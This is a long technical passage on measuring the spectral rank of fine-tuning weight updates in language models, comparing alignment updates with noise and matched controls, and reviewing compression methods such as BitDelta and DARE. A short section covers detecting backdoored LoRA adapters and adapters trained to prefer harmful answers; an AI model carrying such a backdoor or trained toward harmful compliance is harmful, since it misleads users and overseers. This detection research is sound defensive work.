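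Reinforcement learning produces a similar mixture. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) studies training with automatically checkable rewards. It reports updates with one large singular value, then a rapid fall and a long, almost linear decline. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the strongest direction, but that direction did not hold most of the energy, and the effective rank remained substantial. The paper takes the orderly decline as a sign that training rather than random noise created the tail. That inference is weak because the singular values of a large random square matrix also decline almost linearly over most of their range.

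A single measure can also hide how an update develops. Zhang and colleagues tracked the entropy effective rank of LoRA updates during preference training of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It fell early, partly recovered, and then levelled off. The full spectra showed that a few leading singular values kept separating from the others while the tail persisted, but the rank curve alone might suggest that the update had become concentrated and then begun to spread out again.

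### Which measure answers which question

To find how large a low-rank copy of an update would have to be, a researcher should use an energy rank. Keeping the k strongest directions of a matrix gives its closest rank-k approximation, so the 90% energy rank is the smallest rank that can reproduce the update with at most 10% of its energy missing. It does not measure how much the missing 10% affects the model's behaviour.

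Stable rank is the natural measure of how far the strongest direction dominates. It takes little compute, since it requires only the largest singular value and the sum of the matrix's squared entries (its energy), but it depends heavily on one direction. The participation ratio takes more of the large singular values into account. It equals the squared energy of ΔW divided by the energy of ΔWᵀΔW, so it doesn't need a singular value decomposition. If the two measures differ greatly, or if stable rank jumps when we leave out the strongest direction, a single outlier may be responsible.

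The threshold count is most useful when the cutoff comes from outside the spectrum, as the simulated rounding floor does. A cutoff of 1% of the largest singular value is arbitrary, and it moves whenever that value changes.

Entropy effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are distributed, but when there is a long tail of small values, it barely responds to changes in the largest ones. If we double the largest singular value in the worked example from 30 to 60, the strongest direction's share of the energy rises from 47% to 78%. The entropy effective rank falls only from 932 to 840, which still suggests a widely spread update. This makes it a poor test of whether alignment training produces a few dominant directions, although it may be needed for comparison with earlier work.

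No raw value is enough to call an update concentrated, because even a random matrix's value depends on the measure and the matrix's shape.

### Averaging over matrices of different shapes

The hundreds of weight matrices in a language model don't all have the same maximum rank. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the key and value matrices are 128 by 896, so their rank cannot exceed 128. The other attention and MLP matrices can reach rank 896. Altaf divides each measure by its matrix's maximum rank before averaging, so that larger matrices don't dominate the average just because they have more directions.

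Dividing stable rank by its maximum possible value changes what it measures. The fraction shows how much of the available rank an update uses, while the undivided stable rank shows roughly how many directions it has. In the Qwen instruction-tuning update, stable rank averaged 0.032 of the maximum for query matrices and 0.251 for value matrices. The undivided averages were much closer, at about 29 and 32, because the value matrices have a smaller maximum rank. A table that reports one measure by matrix type, along with the matrix shapes, lets readers calculate the other.

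An overall average can also give small matrices disproportionate influence. Altaf's mean of 0.097 counts each of the seven matrix types in a Qwen2.5-0.5B layer equally. Value matrices account for 37% of the sum, although they hold less than 1% of the weights in these matrices. Weighting each type by its number of weights would give about 0.088. The difference is small here only because the largest matrices have values near or above the overall mean.

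The average stable rank also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the inversion. In Altaf's Qwen update, the strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, and inverting that average gives a stable rank of about 24. Computing each matrix's stable rank first and then averaging gives about 52, because a few matrices with very even spectra raise the mean a lot. Zhang and colleagues report the median over matrices, which limits the influence of such cases but is not directly comparable to a mean from another paper.

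For LoRA, the relevant maximum is the rank limit, not the size of the matrix. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 64. A query matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B has dimension 896, so dividing by the matrix size would give at most about 7%, even if training used all 64 directions equally.

Averaging can also hide differences between matrix types and layers. Biderman and colleagues found higher energy ranks in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and lower ranks in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. Leaving out the MLP matrices or measuring only a few middle layers would therefore change a model-wide average, so researchers need to list the matrices they included.

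### Reporting the whole spectrum

We can calculate all five measures from the singular values, but we can't recover the singular values from any one measure. The worked spectrum has a stable rank of 2.11. So does a matrix with just three non-zero singular values, 30, 30 and 9.95, because its total energy is also about 1,899. That matrix has two strong directions and almost nothing else, while the worked spectrum has a thousand directions and more than half its energy in the tail.

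Two curves for each matrix type show the difference. The first plots each singular value as a fraction of the largest, and the second plots the share of energy in the k strongest directions as k increases. A logarithmic scale for k keeps the first few directions visible. The singular values take little space to save, since a 4,096 by 4,096 update has only 4,096 of them. Altaf released them for every update in the study, so other researchers can apply a different cutoff or formula without repeating the training.

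Even the full spectrum does not show an update's directions, and updates of equal size can have very different effects. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) separated the part of each update that only rescales the pretrained matrix's singular directions. In a chain of models trained from Qwen3-8B, removing this part lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by 4.3 points, while removing the same amount of energy in a random direction lowered it by 15.2 points. The pattern reversed in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Removing the rescaling part there lowered the average score by 20.3 points, and the model often reconsidered its answer repeatedly without finishing.

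## Comparing the result with noise and with ordinary fine-tuning

In Altaf's instruction-tuning update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the changes to the value matrices have an average stable rank of 0.251, as a fraction of the maximum. Random matrices of the same shape average 0.535, so these changes are concentrated. But for the query matrices in the same model, random matrices of the same shape produce 0.25. A rank measurement therefore means little without its noise baseline, which is the same measure computed on a random matrix of the same shape.

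### The stable rank of a random matrix

Suppose we fill an m by n matrix with independent random numbers that have mean zero and variance s². Each of the mn entries adds s² to the energy on average, so the total is close to mns². The Marchenko–Pastur law, which two Soviet mathematicians proved in 1967, describes how the singular values of such a matrix are distributed when it is large. They spread over a range from s|√m − √n| to s(√m + √n), and the largest lies close to the upper end. Dividing the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction gives the predicted stable rank:

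mns² / (s²(√m + √n)²) = mn / (√m + √n)²

The variance cancels, so the baseline doesn't depend on how large the update's entries are. For an 896 by 896 matrix, (√m + √n)² is 4 × 896, so the baseline is 896² / (4 × 896) = 224, a quarter of full rank. For a 4,864 by 896 matrix, (√m + √n)² is about 9,935, so the baseline is 4,358,144 / 9,935, or about 439, which is 0.49 of full rank.

| Matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dimensions | Predicted stable rank | As a fraction of the maximum | Measured on noise |
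|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, output | 896 and 896 | 224 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Key, value | 128 and 896 | 67 | 0.527 | 0.54 |
| MLP (all three) | 4,864 and 896 | 439 | 0.490 | 0.49 |

The last column comes from Altaf, who subtracted one random initialization of the model from another. The baseline depends on shape because the singular values of a square random matrix go almost down to zero, while those of a 128 by 896 matrix range only from about 18.6s to 41.2s. The thinner matrix's singular values are closer together, so its stable rank is a larger fraction of the maximum. Other measures have their own baselines; for example, the same law gives noise a participation ratio of mn/(m + n), which is half of full rank for a square matrix and 0.84 of full rank for the MLP matrices above.

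Statisticians have long used noise in this way. In 1965 the psychologist John Horn introduced parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many underlying factors explain a set of test scores. It keeps only the factors that account for more variation than the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) derives which singular values to keep in order to recover, with the least error, a low-rank matrix hidden under random noise. For an n by n matrix with noise of standard deviation s in each entry, the threshold is (4/√3)√n·s, or about 2.31√n·s. This is roughly 15% higher than the largest singular value of the noise alone, which is about 2√n·s. The threshold is higher because directions just above the noise level are so mixed with noise that keeping them adds more error than it removes.

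That threshold assumes everything apart from the low-rank signal is noise, which may not be true of a weight update. Chance doesn't explain a direction stronger than any in a random matrix of equal energy, but a weaker direction may still be something the model learned.

### How far an update lies from noise

Altaf measures the gap to noise as one minus the update's value divided by the noise value, using averages over all the attention and MLP matrices. A gap of zero means that the update looks random by that measure. These are the results for instruction tuning on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the model's pretrained weights for comparison:

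| Measure, as a fraction of the maximum | Update | Noise | Gap to noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, 1% cutoff | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 |

The update is 2% or 78% below noise, depending on the measure. In SmolLM2-360M, the gaps are about 5% and 93%. When the project began, Altaf thought fine-tuning looked almost like noise, because the update's threshold count of 97% is so close to the 99.6% for noise. Biderman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion after finding that the spectrum of a fine-tuned weight matrix resembled that of the pretrained matrix plus weak random noise. But comparing full weight matrices hides most of the update's structure.

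The gap grows down the table because the later measures give more weight to the head of the spectrum. Any spectrum with a stronger head than noise would show this pattern, so it does not reveal anything specific to fine-tuning. The percentages are also only roughly comparable between measures, so comparing different updates on one measure is safer than comparing different measures of one update.

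Noise is also an easy baseline to beat. Even the difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than noise. Pretrained weights are a harder reference because training has already concentrated their spectrum. The Qwen instruction-tuning update has a stable rank 46% lower than the weights it modifies, and the SmolLM2 update is 82% lower than its own pretrained weights. These figures are averages, and Qwen's MLP output matrices are an exception, where the update scores 0.139 and the pretrained weights 0.135. The threshold count doesn't distinguish the update from the pretrained weights in Qwen, since both are at about 97% of full rank.

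### Matched training on Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

An update can be more concentrated than both noise and the pretrained weights for reasons unrelated to instructions. To test this, Altaf trained the same two base models with the same optimizer settings and number of tokens, but replaced the instruction data with Wikipedia articles or Python code. A further control scrambled the word order within each Wikipedia article, which left word frequencies unchanged but removed nearly everything else a model could learn.

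| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code, same number of tokens | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, same number of steps | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

Instruction tuning does not stand out in either model. In SmolLM2, its value is between those for Wikipedia and code, and in Qwen, the three runs with equal numbers of tokens have almost the same value.

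To judge such small differences, Altaf used a bootstrap over layers, which repeatedly draws layers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference each time. It draws whole layers because the matrices within a layer are not independent. In Qwen, the 95% interval for the difference between the instruction and Wikipedia updates ran from −0.001 to +0.010. This doesn't prove the two are equal, but any difference is tiny compared with the 0.34 distance between either update and noise.

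A bootstrap interval of this kind describes variation between the layers of one trained model, but not how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. To estimate this, Altaf repeated the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs with a new random seed and a new sample of data. Stable rank moved by at most 0.0014 in Qwen and 0.0003 in SmolLM2. The differences between datasets in SmolLM2 are much larger than this, so the data affects concentration there, though two seeds give only a rough idea of the variation.

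The controls also match instruction tuning imperfectly. Python files are long, so the code runs with the same number of tokens took only about 700 optimizer steps, compared with about 1,850 for instructions. Matching the steps instead required about 2.6 times as many tokens and moved the code updates further from the instruction updates. Instruction tuning calculated its training loss only on the answers, while the controls used every token. No single control can match the tokens, steps and loss calculation together, so a small difference in rank between an aligned model and one control is weak evidence of anything specific to alignment.

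Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in the strongest direction in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly pushed the model towards common words. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the average correlation between the strongest directions and word frequency was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instruction tuning and 0.19 for code. The tendency is too widespread to explain why scrambled text is so extreme, and the cause remains unknown. An update can still have a very low stable rank when the model has learned almost nothing useful.

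### Preference training with half the labels swapped

Preference training allows a stricter control, because we can remove the preference and keep the text. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by an AI model. For the control run, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs. The prompts, answers and amount of training stayed the same, but the labels no longer favoured either kind of answer overall.

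On about 190 held-out pairs, the normal run preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and a second seed did so 74% of the time. The control, trained with half the preferences swapped, was at chance (51%). The spectra were nearly the same, with a stable rank of 0.053 for the normal run and 0.055 for the control. The updates had the same overall size, and their strongest directions held 5.8% and 5.7% of the energy, respectively. The stable ranks differed by less than 4%, though this was slightly more than the difference between the two normal seeds.

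Stable rank was 0.097 for instruction tuning and 0.053 for preference training. This control had almost the same value as preference training without learning any preference, so something else about that stage of training must concentrate the update. Without the control, readers could have mistakenly attributed the lower stable rank to learning preferences.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that a dominant head may form only when prompts and preferences are consistent. They replaced the answer pairs for some prompts with pairs from other prompts. Performance dropped sharply when they did this to all of the training data, but they did not measure the effect on the spectrum. Altaf's control shows that a concentrated head can form without a consistent preference. It isn't a direct test of the hypothesis, because it corrupts the data differently and trains all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

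The training method can affect the effective rank of a weight update. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on mathematics problems with eight models and tracked an entropy effective rank calculated from squared singular values. This rank fell throughout reinforcement learning at every learning rate they tried, but in supervised fine-tuning with intermediate learning rates, it began to rise after about 25 steps.

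Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time to find the cause. Replacing the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers made little difference. But when they scored several answers to each problem and subtracted the group's average from each score, supervised training on a fixed set of answers behaved like reinforcement learning. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the subtraction cancels much of what the answers to a problem have in common and weakens the random variation that would otherwise spread energy over more directions. The subtraction also gives wrong answers a negative weight, whereas the earlier setup ignored them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cancellation from the effect of using wrong answers.

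This training changed the spectrum in a consistent way even though none of it concerned safety. If an aligned model was trained with reinforcement learning and its control with supervised fine-tuning, a difference in rank could come entirely from the training method. A matched control therefore has to use the same method, as the half-swapped DPO run does.

### Comparing directions and their signs

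Two updates can have the same spectrum and point in completely different directions. Altaf compared directions in two ways. Subspace overlap takes the 16 strongest output directions of each update, and measures how much of the space they span is shared:

overlap = ‖UₐᵀU_b‖² / 16

Here the columns of Uₐ and U_b are the 16 directions of each update, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space. Random directions give an overlap of 16/m for a matrix with m outputs, which averages 0.04 over the matrices in Qwen and 0.02 over those in SmolLM2.

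In SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data had overlaps of 0.34 to 0.51, while runs on different data had overlaps of 0.12 to 0.13. In Qwen, the overlaps were 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different data. The data therefore affects the directions of an update more than its concentration. Even runs on unrelated data had several times the overlap expected by chance, so some directions seem to be common to fine-tuning in general.

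Overlap ignores sign. An update ΔW and its negative, −ΔW, have the same singular values and span the same directions, so their overlap is 1 and every rank measure is the same for both, even though adding one to a model cancels the other. The signed cosine distinguishes them. It is the sum of the products of the two updates' matching entries, divided by both updates' lengths. Altaf used the same cosine to check parent checkpoints. The cosine is −1 for opposite updates and typically within about 0.001 of zero for two random 896 by 896 matrices.

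This matters for the preference control, because swapping a pair reverses the direction in which it pushes the model:

| Pair of DPO updates | Subspace overlap | Signed cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences, seeds 1 and 2 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 16% |
| Real preferences (seed 1) and half-swapped | 0.27 | 0.040 | 100% |
| Real preferences (seed 2) and half-swapped | not reported | 0.001 | 16% |

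The overlaps are nearly equal, but the signed cosine is 0.084 when both runs learned the preferences and close to zero when only one did. Preference learning may not explain all of this difference. The top and bottom rows have the same share of training pairs in common, but those pairs could still account for some of it. A shared pair pushes two normal runs in the same direction, while it is equally likely to push the half-swapped run in either direction. Because there is only one half-swapped run, on one model, Altaf doesn't treat the cosine as a pure measurement of preference.

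Cosines between updates also need a chance baseline, because random updates in a space this large are almost always nearly perpendicular. Qi and colleagues compared updates from supervised training with those from the reinforcement or preference training that followed, using the part of each update that mixes the pretrained matrix's singular directions. They built a random baseline for each set of matrix shapes. All twelve cosines were small, but nine differed from chance, six of them in the negative direction. In those six, the later stage slightly reversed the earlier one, an effect that would be missed if every small cosine were treated as zero.

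Qi and colleagues also report that a supervised run and a reinforcement learning run, both listed as starting from Qwen3-14B, produced nearly identical updates. They take this as a sign that data and compute matter more than the choice of algorithm. But the updates could also look alike because both runs started from the base version instead, in which case the difference between the official base and instruction-tuned checkpoints would make up most of each measured update. Both updates are about 8% of the size of the weights, while four of the other five reinforcement learning updates measured from a base model are between 0.1% and 0.5%. Altaf found a similar difference, 8.4%, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B.

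### Released models

Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion parameters, because developers train these models much more heavily than is possible on a single small graphics card. Seven pairs were a base model and its instruction-tuned version, three were successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three involved versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for code or mathematics. In all thirteen, the threshold count was between 91% and 99% of full rank, and the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Each pair's update matrices had, on average, between 22 and 243 directions stronger than any in a random matrix of equal energy. The lowest stable ranks came from the OLMo preference and reinforcement learning stages, where rounding makes the updates hard to interpret.

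Alignment updates were again not consistently more or less concentrated than updates from ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the code version's update had a stable rank of 0.194, which is more concentrated than the instruction-tuned version's 0.280. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the instruction-tuned version's update was the most concentrated, at 0.051, compared with 0.191 for code and 0.200 for mathematics. The amount of training may explain part of this, because the specialized models' updates were about as large as the weights themselves. The update in the official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B was also far less concentrated than the one in Altaf's own instruction-tuned model, which had a stable rank of 0.097 and started from the same base.

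The range was even wider across the 42 updates, from 12 training pipelines, that Qi and colleagues studied. The average stable rank, not divided by the maximum, ran from 6.6 to 382. For comparison, a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of 1,024. Qi and colleagues saw no clear geometric difference between supervised and reinforcement learning updates as groups.

The released pairs show that the head and long tail occur in larger models, but they can't be used to isolate the effect of alignment because their data and training methods differ in many ways. The controlled evidence comes from one author's experiments on two models with no more than half a billion parameters. The preference control used only one of these models, which had learned the preferences modestly well. Stronger preference training, or safety training on a much larger model, could change the spectrum in ways that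 could not be seen in these experiments.

### Can the weights reveal the training objective?

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Altaf's. Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten "healthy" adapters were trained to imitate preferred answers from Anthropic's collection of human judgements. Others were trained using DPO with the labels reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. Paul made another ten without training, by computing directions from the model's activations and writing them into the adapter.

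For each matrix, Paul recorded the update's size, measures of its spectrum such as stable rank, and the cosines between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier then perfectly separated every pair of categories it was tested on, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

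Some of these separations are less informative than they look. The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the harmful ones from DPO, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognizing the training method. A matched control would have used DPO with unreversed labels. The comparison between the two kinds of reversed preference avoids this problem, because both used DPO with the same settings, but its test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. With that split, the 0.83 scored by the value matrices alone means that five of the six possible pairs were in the right order.

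Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of updates varies most, gives stronger evidence. The main direction of variation among the preference-trained adapters separated the two objectives perfectly and was almost uncorrelated with training length. However, all these runs used one random seed and 200 training examples. If the runs for each objective repeated the same 200 examples for different lengths, the separation may reflect those examples as much as the objective. Training on several independent samples for each objective would show whether it does.

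The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In Paul's classifier, the features based on direction had average weights ten times as large as those based on the shape of the spectrum. In an earlier trial, the adapters' behaviour had diverged the most after 600 steps of harmful preference training, but their average size, effective rank and stable rank were all within 4% of the healthy values. Differences in shape between individual matrices may still carry some information that averaging removes. In a pilot with six adapters, shape features alone separated the two objectives, though six adapters are too few to establish this.

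Other work finds information about training in an update's directions. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue that the strongest directions of ΔW encode the main abilities that fine-tuning added. They use these directions to monitor a model as it runs. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) combines geometric and spectral features to look for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a hidden trigger activates. Its detector perfectly separated poisoned from harmless adapters on held-out tests with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

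Such signatures may not carry over to other ways of changing a model. Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO adapters to adapters built from activations. It rated all of the activation-based adapters healthier than every DPO adapter, even though they had reduced the model to incoherent text. Results from LoRA may not extend to full fine-tuning either. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weights differently even when they perform equally well on the task.

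## What compressing an update shows and does not show

The measures in the last two sections describe ΔW as a matrix, while a compression experiment tests whether a compressed version of ΔW is sufficient to preserve the model's behaviour. The experiment does not test causal concentration, which is a claim about what is necessary for that behaviour.

Redundancy can make an update very compressible even when its effect is not concentrated in any small part. Similarly, if a disk holds ten copies of a file, we can delete any nine and lose nothing, so no single copy is essential.

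### What the best low-rank copy preserves

The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 is the reason that an update's k strongest directions form its closest rank-k copy. It measures distance by the sum of squared differences between entries, so the error is the energy of the discarded directions:

‖ΔW − ΔWₖ‖² = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + … + σₙ²

Storing a rank-k copy of an m by n matrix takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a copy of rank 128 takes one sixteenth of the space, and a copy above rank 2,048 takes more space than the original. In Altaf's instruction-tuning update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the 90% energy rank averaged 54% of the maximum, so truncating a square matrix at that rank would save no space.

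The theorem guarantees the closest matrix, which need not give the closest behaviour. If vᵢ is the input direction paired with σᵢ, the average squared error in the matrix's output is

average of ‖(ΔW − ΔWₖ)x‖² = Σ σᵢ² × (average of (vᵢᵀx)²), summed over the discarded directions

Each discarded direction therefore matters in proportion to its energy multiplied by the average squared component of real inputs along it. A direction with a hundredth of another's energy matters just as much if that average is a hundred times larger. Some methods try to correct for this. ASVD, for example, adjusts a matrix using statistics of the model's activations before decomposing it, according to *Skill Weaving* (2026). Even then, later layers may amplify a small error or suppress a large one.

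The share of energy kept also does not reflect the size of the update. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every singular value by c multiplies the truncation error by c². Suppose two updates have spectra of the same shape, but one is ten times larger. If both are truncated to keep 90% of their energy, the larger update's truncation error is a hundred times greater, even though every rank measure gives the two updates the same value.

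A few dominant singular values are therefore weak grounds for discarding the others. *LoRE-Merging* (2025) uses such dominance to justify merging low-rank copies of the updates from several fine-tuned models. That can be reasonable for merging, where a smaller update is less likely to interfere with the others, but it doesn't mean that the discarded singular values had no effect.

### Keeping only the signs

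*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the sign of each entry in the update and one scale α per matrix. This takes one bit per entry instead of 16. It first sets each α to the average absolute value of the matrix's entries, then tunes the scales so that the compressed model's outputs on 800 short samples of internet text match those of the original.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the signs take the same space as a rank-128 approximation stored in 16-bit numbers, so the two can be compared at equal size. Liu and colleagues tried both on Llama-2-7B-chat, using TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and MT-Bench, which rates conversations.

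| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no update | 39.0 | 13.6 | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, full update | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| Signs, scales not tuned | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| Signs, scales tuned | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| 128 strongest directions, not tuned | 43.9 | 17.8 | 5.68 |
| 128 strongest directions, tuned | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |
| 16 strongest directions, not tuned | 42.6 | 7.1 | 4.73 |

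The copy built from the update's signs preserves most of the chat model's performance. Before tuning, it clearly beats the rank-128 copy only in conversation. Tuning improves the sign copy and lowers the rank-128 copy's GSM8K score, so part of the final difference between them comes from tuning. The rank-16 copy does worse on GSM8K than the base model, so performance doesn't rise steadily as we restore more of the update's energy.

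The sign matrix also approximates the update poorly by the error measure in the Eckart–Young theorem. Its error is the update's energy minus mnα². If the entries follow a bell curve, this error is 1 − 2/π of the energy, or about 36%. The sign matrix will usually have full or nearly full rank, and Liu and colleagues describe full fine-tuning updates as "fairly high-rank".

The overall strength of the update matters as well as its signs. With untuned scales, the compressed Llama-2-70B-chat scored 41.6 on TruthfulQA, below the base model's 44.8. Tuning the scales raised the score to 51.4, close to the original chat model's 52.8. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that even slight changes to the average that BitDelta uses can degrade performance.

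### Dropping entries at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It sets a random share p of the update's entries to zero, regardless of their size or direction, and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p at 90%, about one entry in ten remains, at ten times its original size. Dropping 90% of the entries, or 99% in the largest models, had little effect on models fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics or code.

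With rescaling, an entry δ becomes δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is still δ and its expected contribution to any output is unchanged. Without rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% of the entries noticeably harmed performance.

DARE preserves the update only on average, and the spread around that average is large. The expected squared error in each entry is δ²p/(1 − p), so dropping 90% of the entries creates an error with nine times the energy of the update. Deleting the entire update would create an error with the same energy as the update. By squared error, the measure used in the Eckart–Young theorem, DARE is therefore worse than having no update, yet the model still works.

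Randomly dropping most of an update's entries can preserve its effect because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 4,096 inputs each contribute the same amount, a, to one output. The true total is 4,096a, and the typical error from dropping 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest is 3 × √4,096 × a = 192a, or about 5%. If the contributions mostly cancel and the true total is around 64a, the error is three times as large as the total. Random dropping therefore preserves effects that many entries produce together but distorts the rest.

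The same calculation suggests that the method should fail for large updates, because the error grows with the update and eventually disrupts what the pretrained weights compute. Yu and colleagues found DARE effective when most of the update's entries were smaller than about 0.002, but not after continued pretraining, when they reached about 0.03. Dropping only 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves sharply reduced performance, because that also deletes what pretraining stored.

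### Heavily trained models are harder to compress

These methods date from 2023 and 2024 and were mostly tested on lightly fine-tuned models. Delta-CoMe, a 2024 method from Ping and colleagues, already allowed for a long tail of weaker directions. *Skill Weaving* describes it as splitting the update into singular directions and storing those with larger singular values at higher precision, while keeping weaker ones at lower precision.

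Li and colleagues tested the older methods on recent models, including several from the Qwen3 family. The average entry of these updates was 0.002 to 0.004 in size, compared with less than 0.0008 in most of the models that the earlier papers used. They measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning each method lost, where 0% matches the fine-tuned model and 100% is no better than the base model:

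| What the method keeps | Storage | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen entries | 1/8 | 86% |
| The largest entries | 1/8 | 53% |
| Signs and a scale (BitDelta) | 1/16 | 56% |
| The strongest directions | 1/16 | 59% |
| The strongest directions | 1/8 | 36% |
| Directions at mixed precision (Delta-CoMe) | 1/8 | 14% |
| Signs, plus a low-rank correction (D-QRELO) | 1/8 | 6% |

At equal storage, keeping only the signs of an update's entries now works about as badly as keeping only its strongest directions. D-QRELO combines the two by storing the signs first, then applying a low-rank approximation to the remaining error. Combining them works much better than using the same storage for more directions. This result fits the spectra in the earlier sections, which have a few strong directions and a long tail, since neither a low-rank approximation nor a sign matrix whose entries all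 have the same magnitude describes both parts well.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. As the average entry of the update grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, the older compression methods performed worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the update's growing size, but its entropy also rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of complexity. A report that "fine-tuning updates compress to one bit" therefore applies to particular models after particular amounts of training. Li and colleagues note that simple methods may still work well on lightly trained models.

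They also compressed one part of the network at a time. Compressing the MLP matrices caused the largest total loss, roughly in proportion to their large number of weights, while compressing the tiny normalization layers caused the largest loss per weight. Compressing early layers usually hurt more than compressing late ones. These results measure sensitivity to error, and the ranking of components can reverse depending on whether we divide the loss by their size.

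Most of these tests cover mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, so we can't tell from good scores on them how well refusals survive compression. A refusal might survive more compression than a long calculation, because it can depend on the first few words of the answer, but it might also fail earlier.

### What a random subset can rule out

If two subsets of an update share no entries and each is enough to produce the behaviour, neither is necessary. DARE at 90% comes close to showing this, because it keeps about a tenth of the entries, chosen at random, and rescales them. If we split an update into ten random, non-overlapping tenths and each worked after rescaling, the behaviour couldn't depend on any one of them. The success of random dropping in lightly tuned models is therefore evidence of redundancy, not of a small mechanism that compression has uncovered.

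Random dropping rules out dependence on a handful of specific entries, but not the possibility that removing a well-chosen 3% would destroy the behaviour. A random tenth of the entries contains about a tenth of every large group of entries. A group that makes up 3% of the update would therefore lose most of its entries, but the remaining ones would be ten times as large and might have the same effect as the full group.

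An update's entries can be redundant even when its effect is concentrated in one direction. If a rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has entries of similar size, randomly dropping entries would barely disturb it, because the remaining ones still add up along the same direction. But the update's whole effect passes through that direction, so removing the direction would destroy it. Researchers therefore have to remove a few directions to learn whether those directions are essential.

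*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) extends the argument to training. It trained a random 1% of the weights in every matrix and froze the rest, using reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It tested 20 random selections for each combination of model and task, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. Nearly all the selections matched or beat training the full model.

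Any two selections had an IoU of about 0.005, meaning they shared about 0.5% of the weights in their union, which is the overlap expected by chance. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that no single subnetwork is privileged, and that the number of trainable weights matters more than which ones they are.

Mukherjee and colleagues succeeded when they retrained only the visibly changed weights. If retraining a random 1% of weights can also succeed, their result is not evidence that the changed weights were special. A random subset of the same size would have been the right comparison.

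Location still mattered at a coarser scale. With the same number of trainable weights, a random selection across the network did better than weights confined to the first or last layer. Performance held up, with slight losses in some cases, down to about 0.05% of the weights, but fell sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger one.

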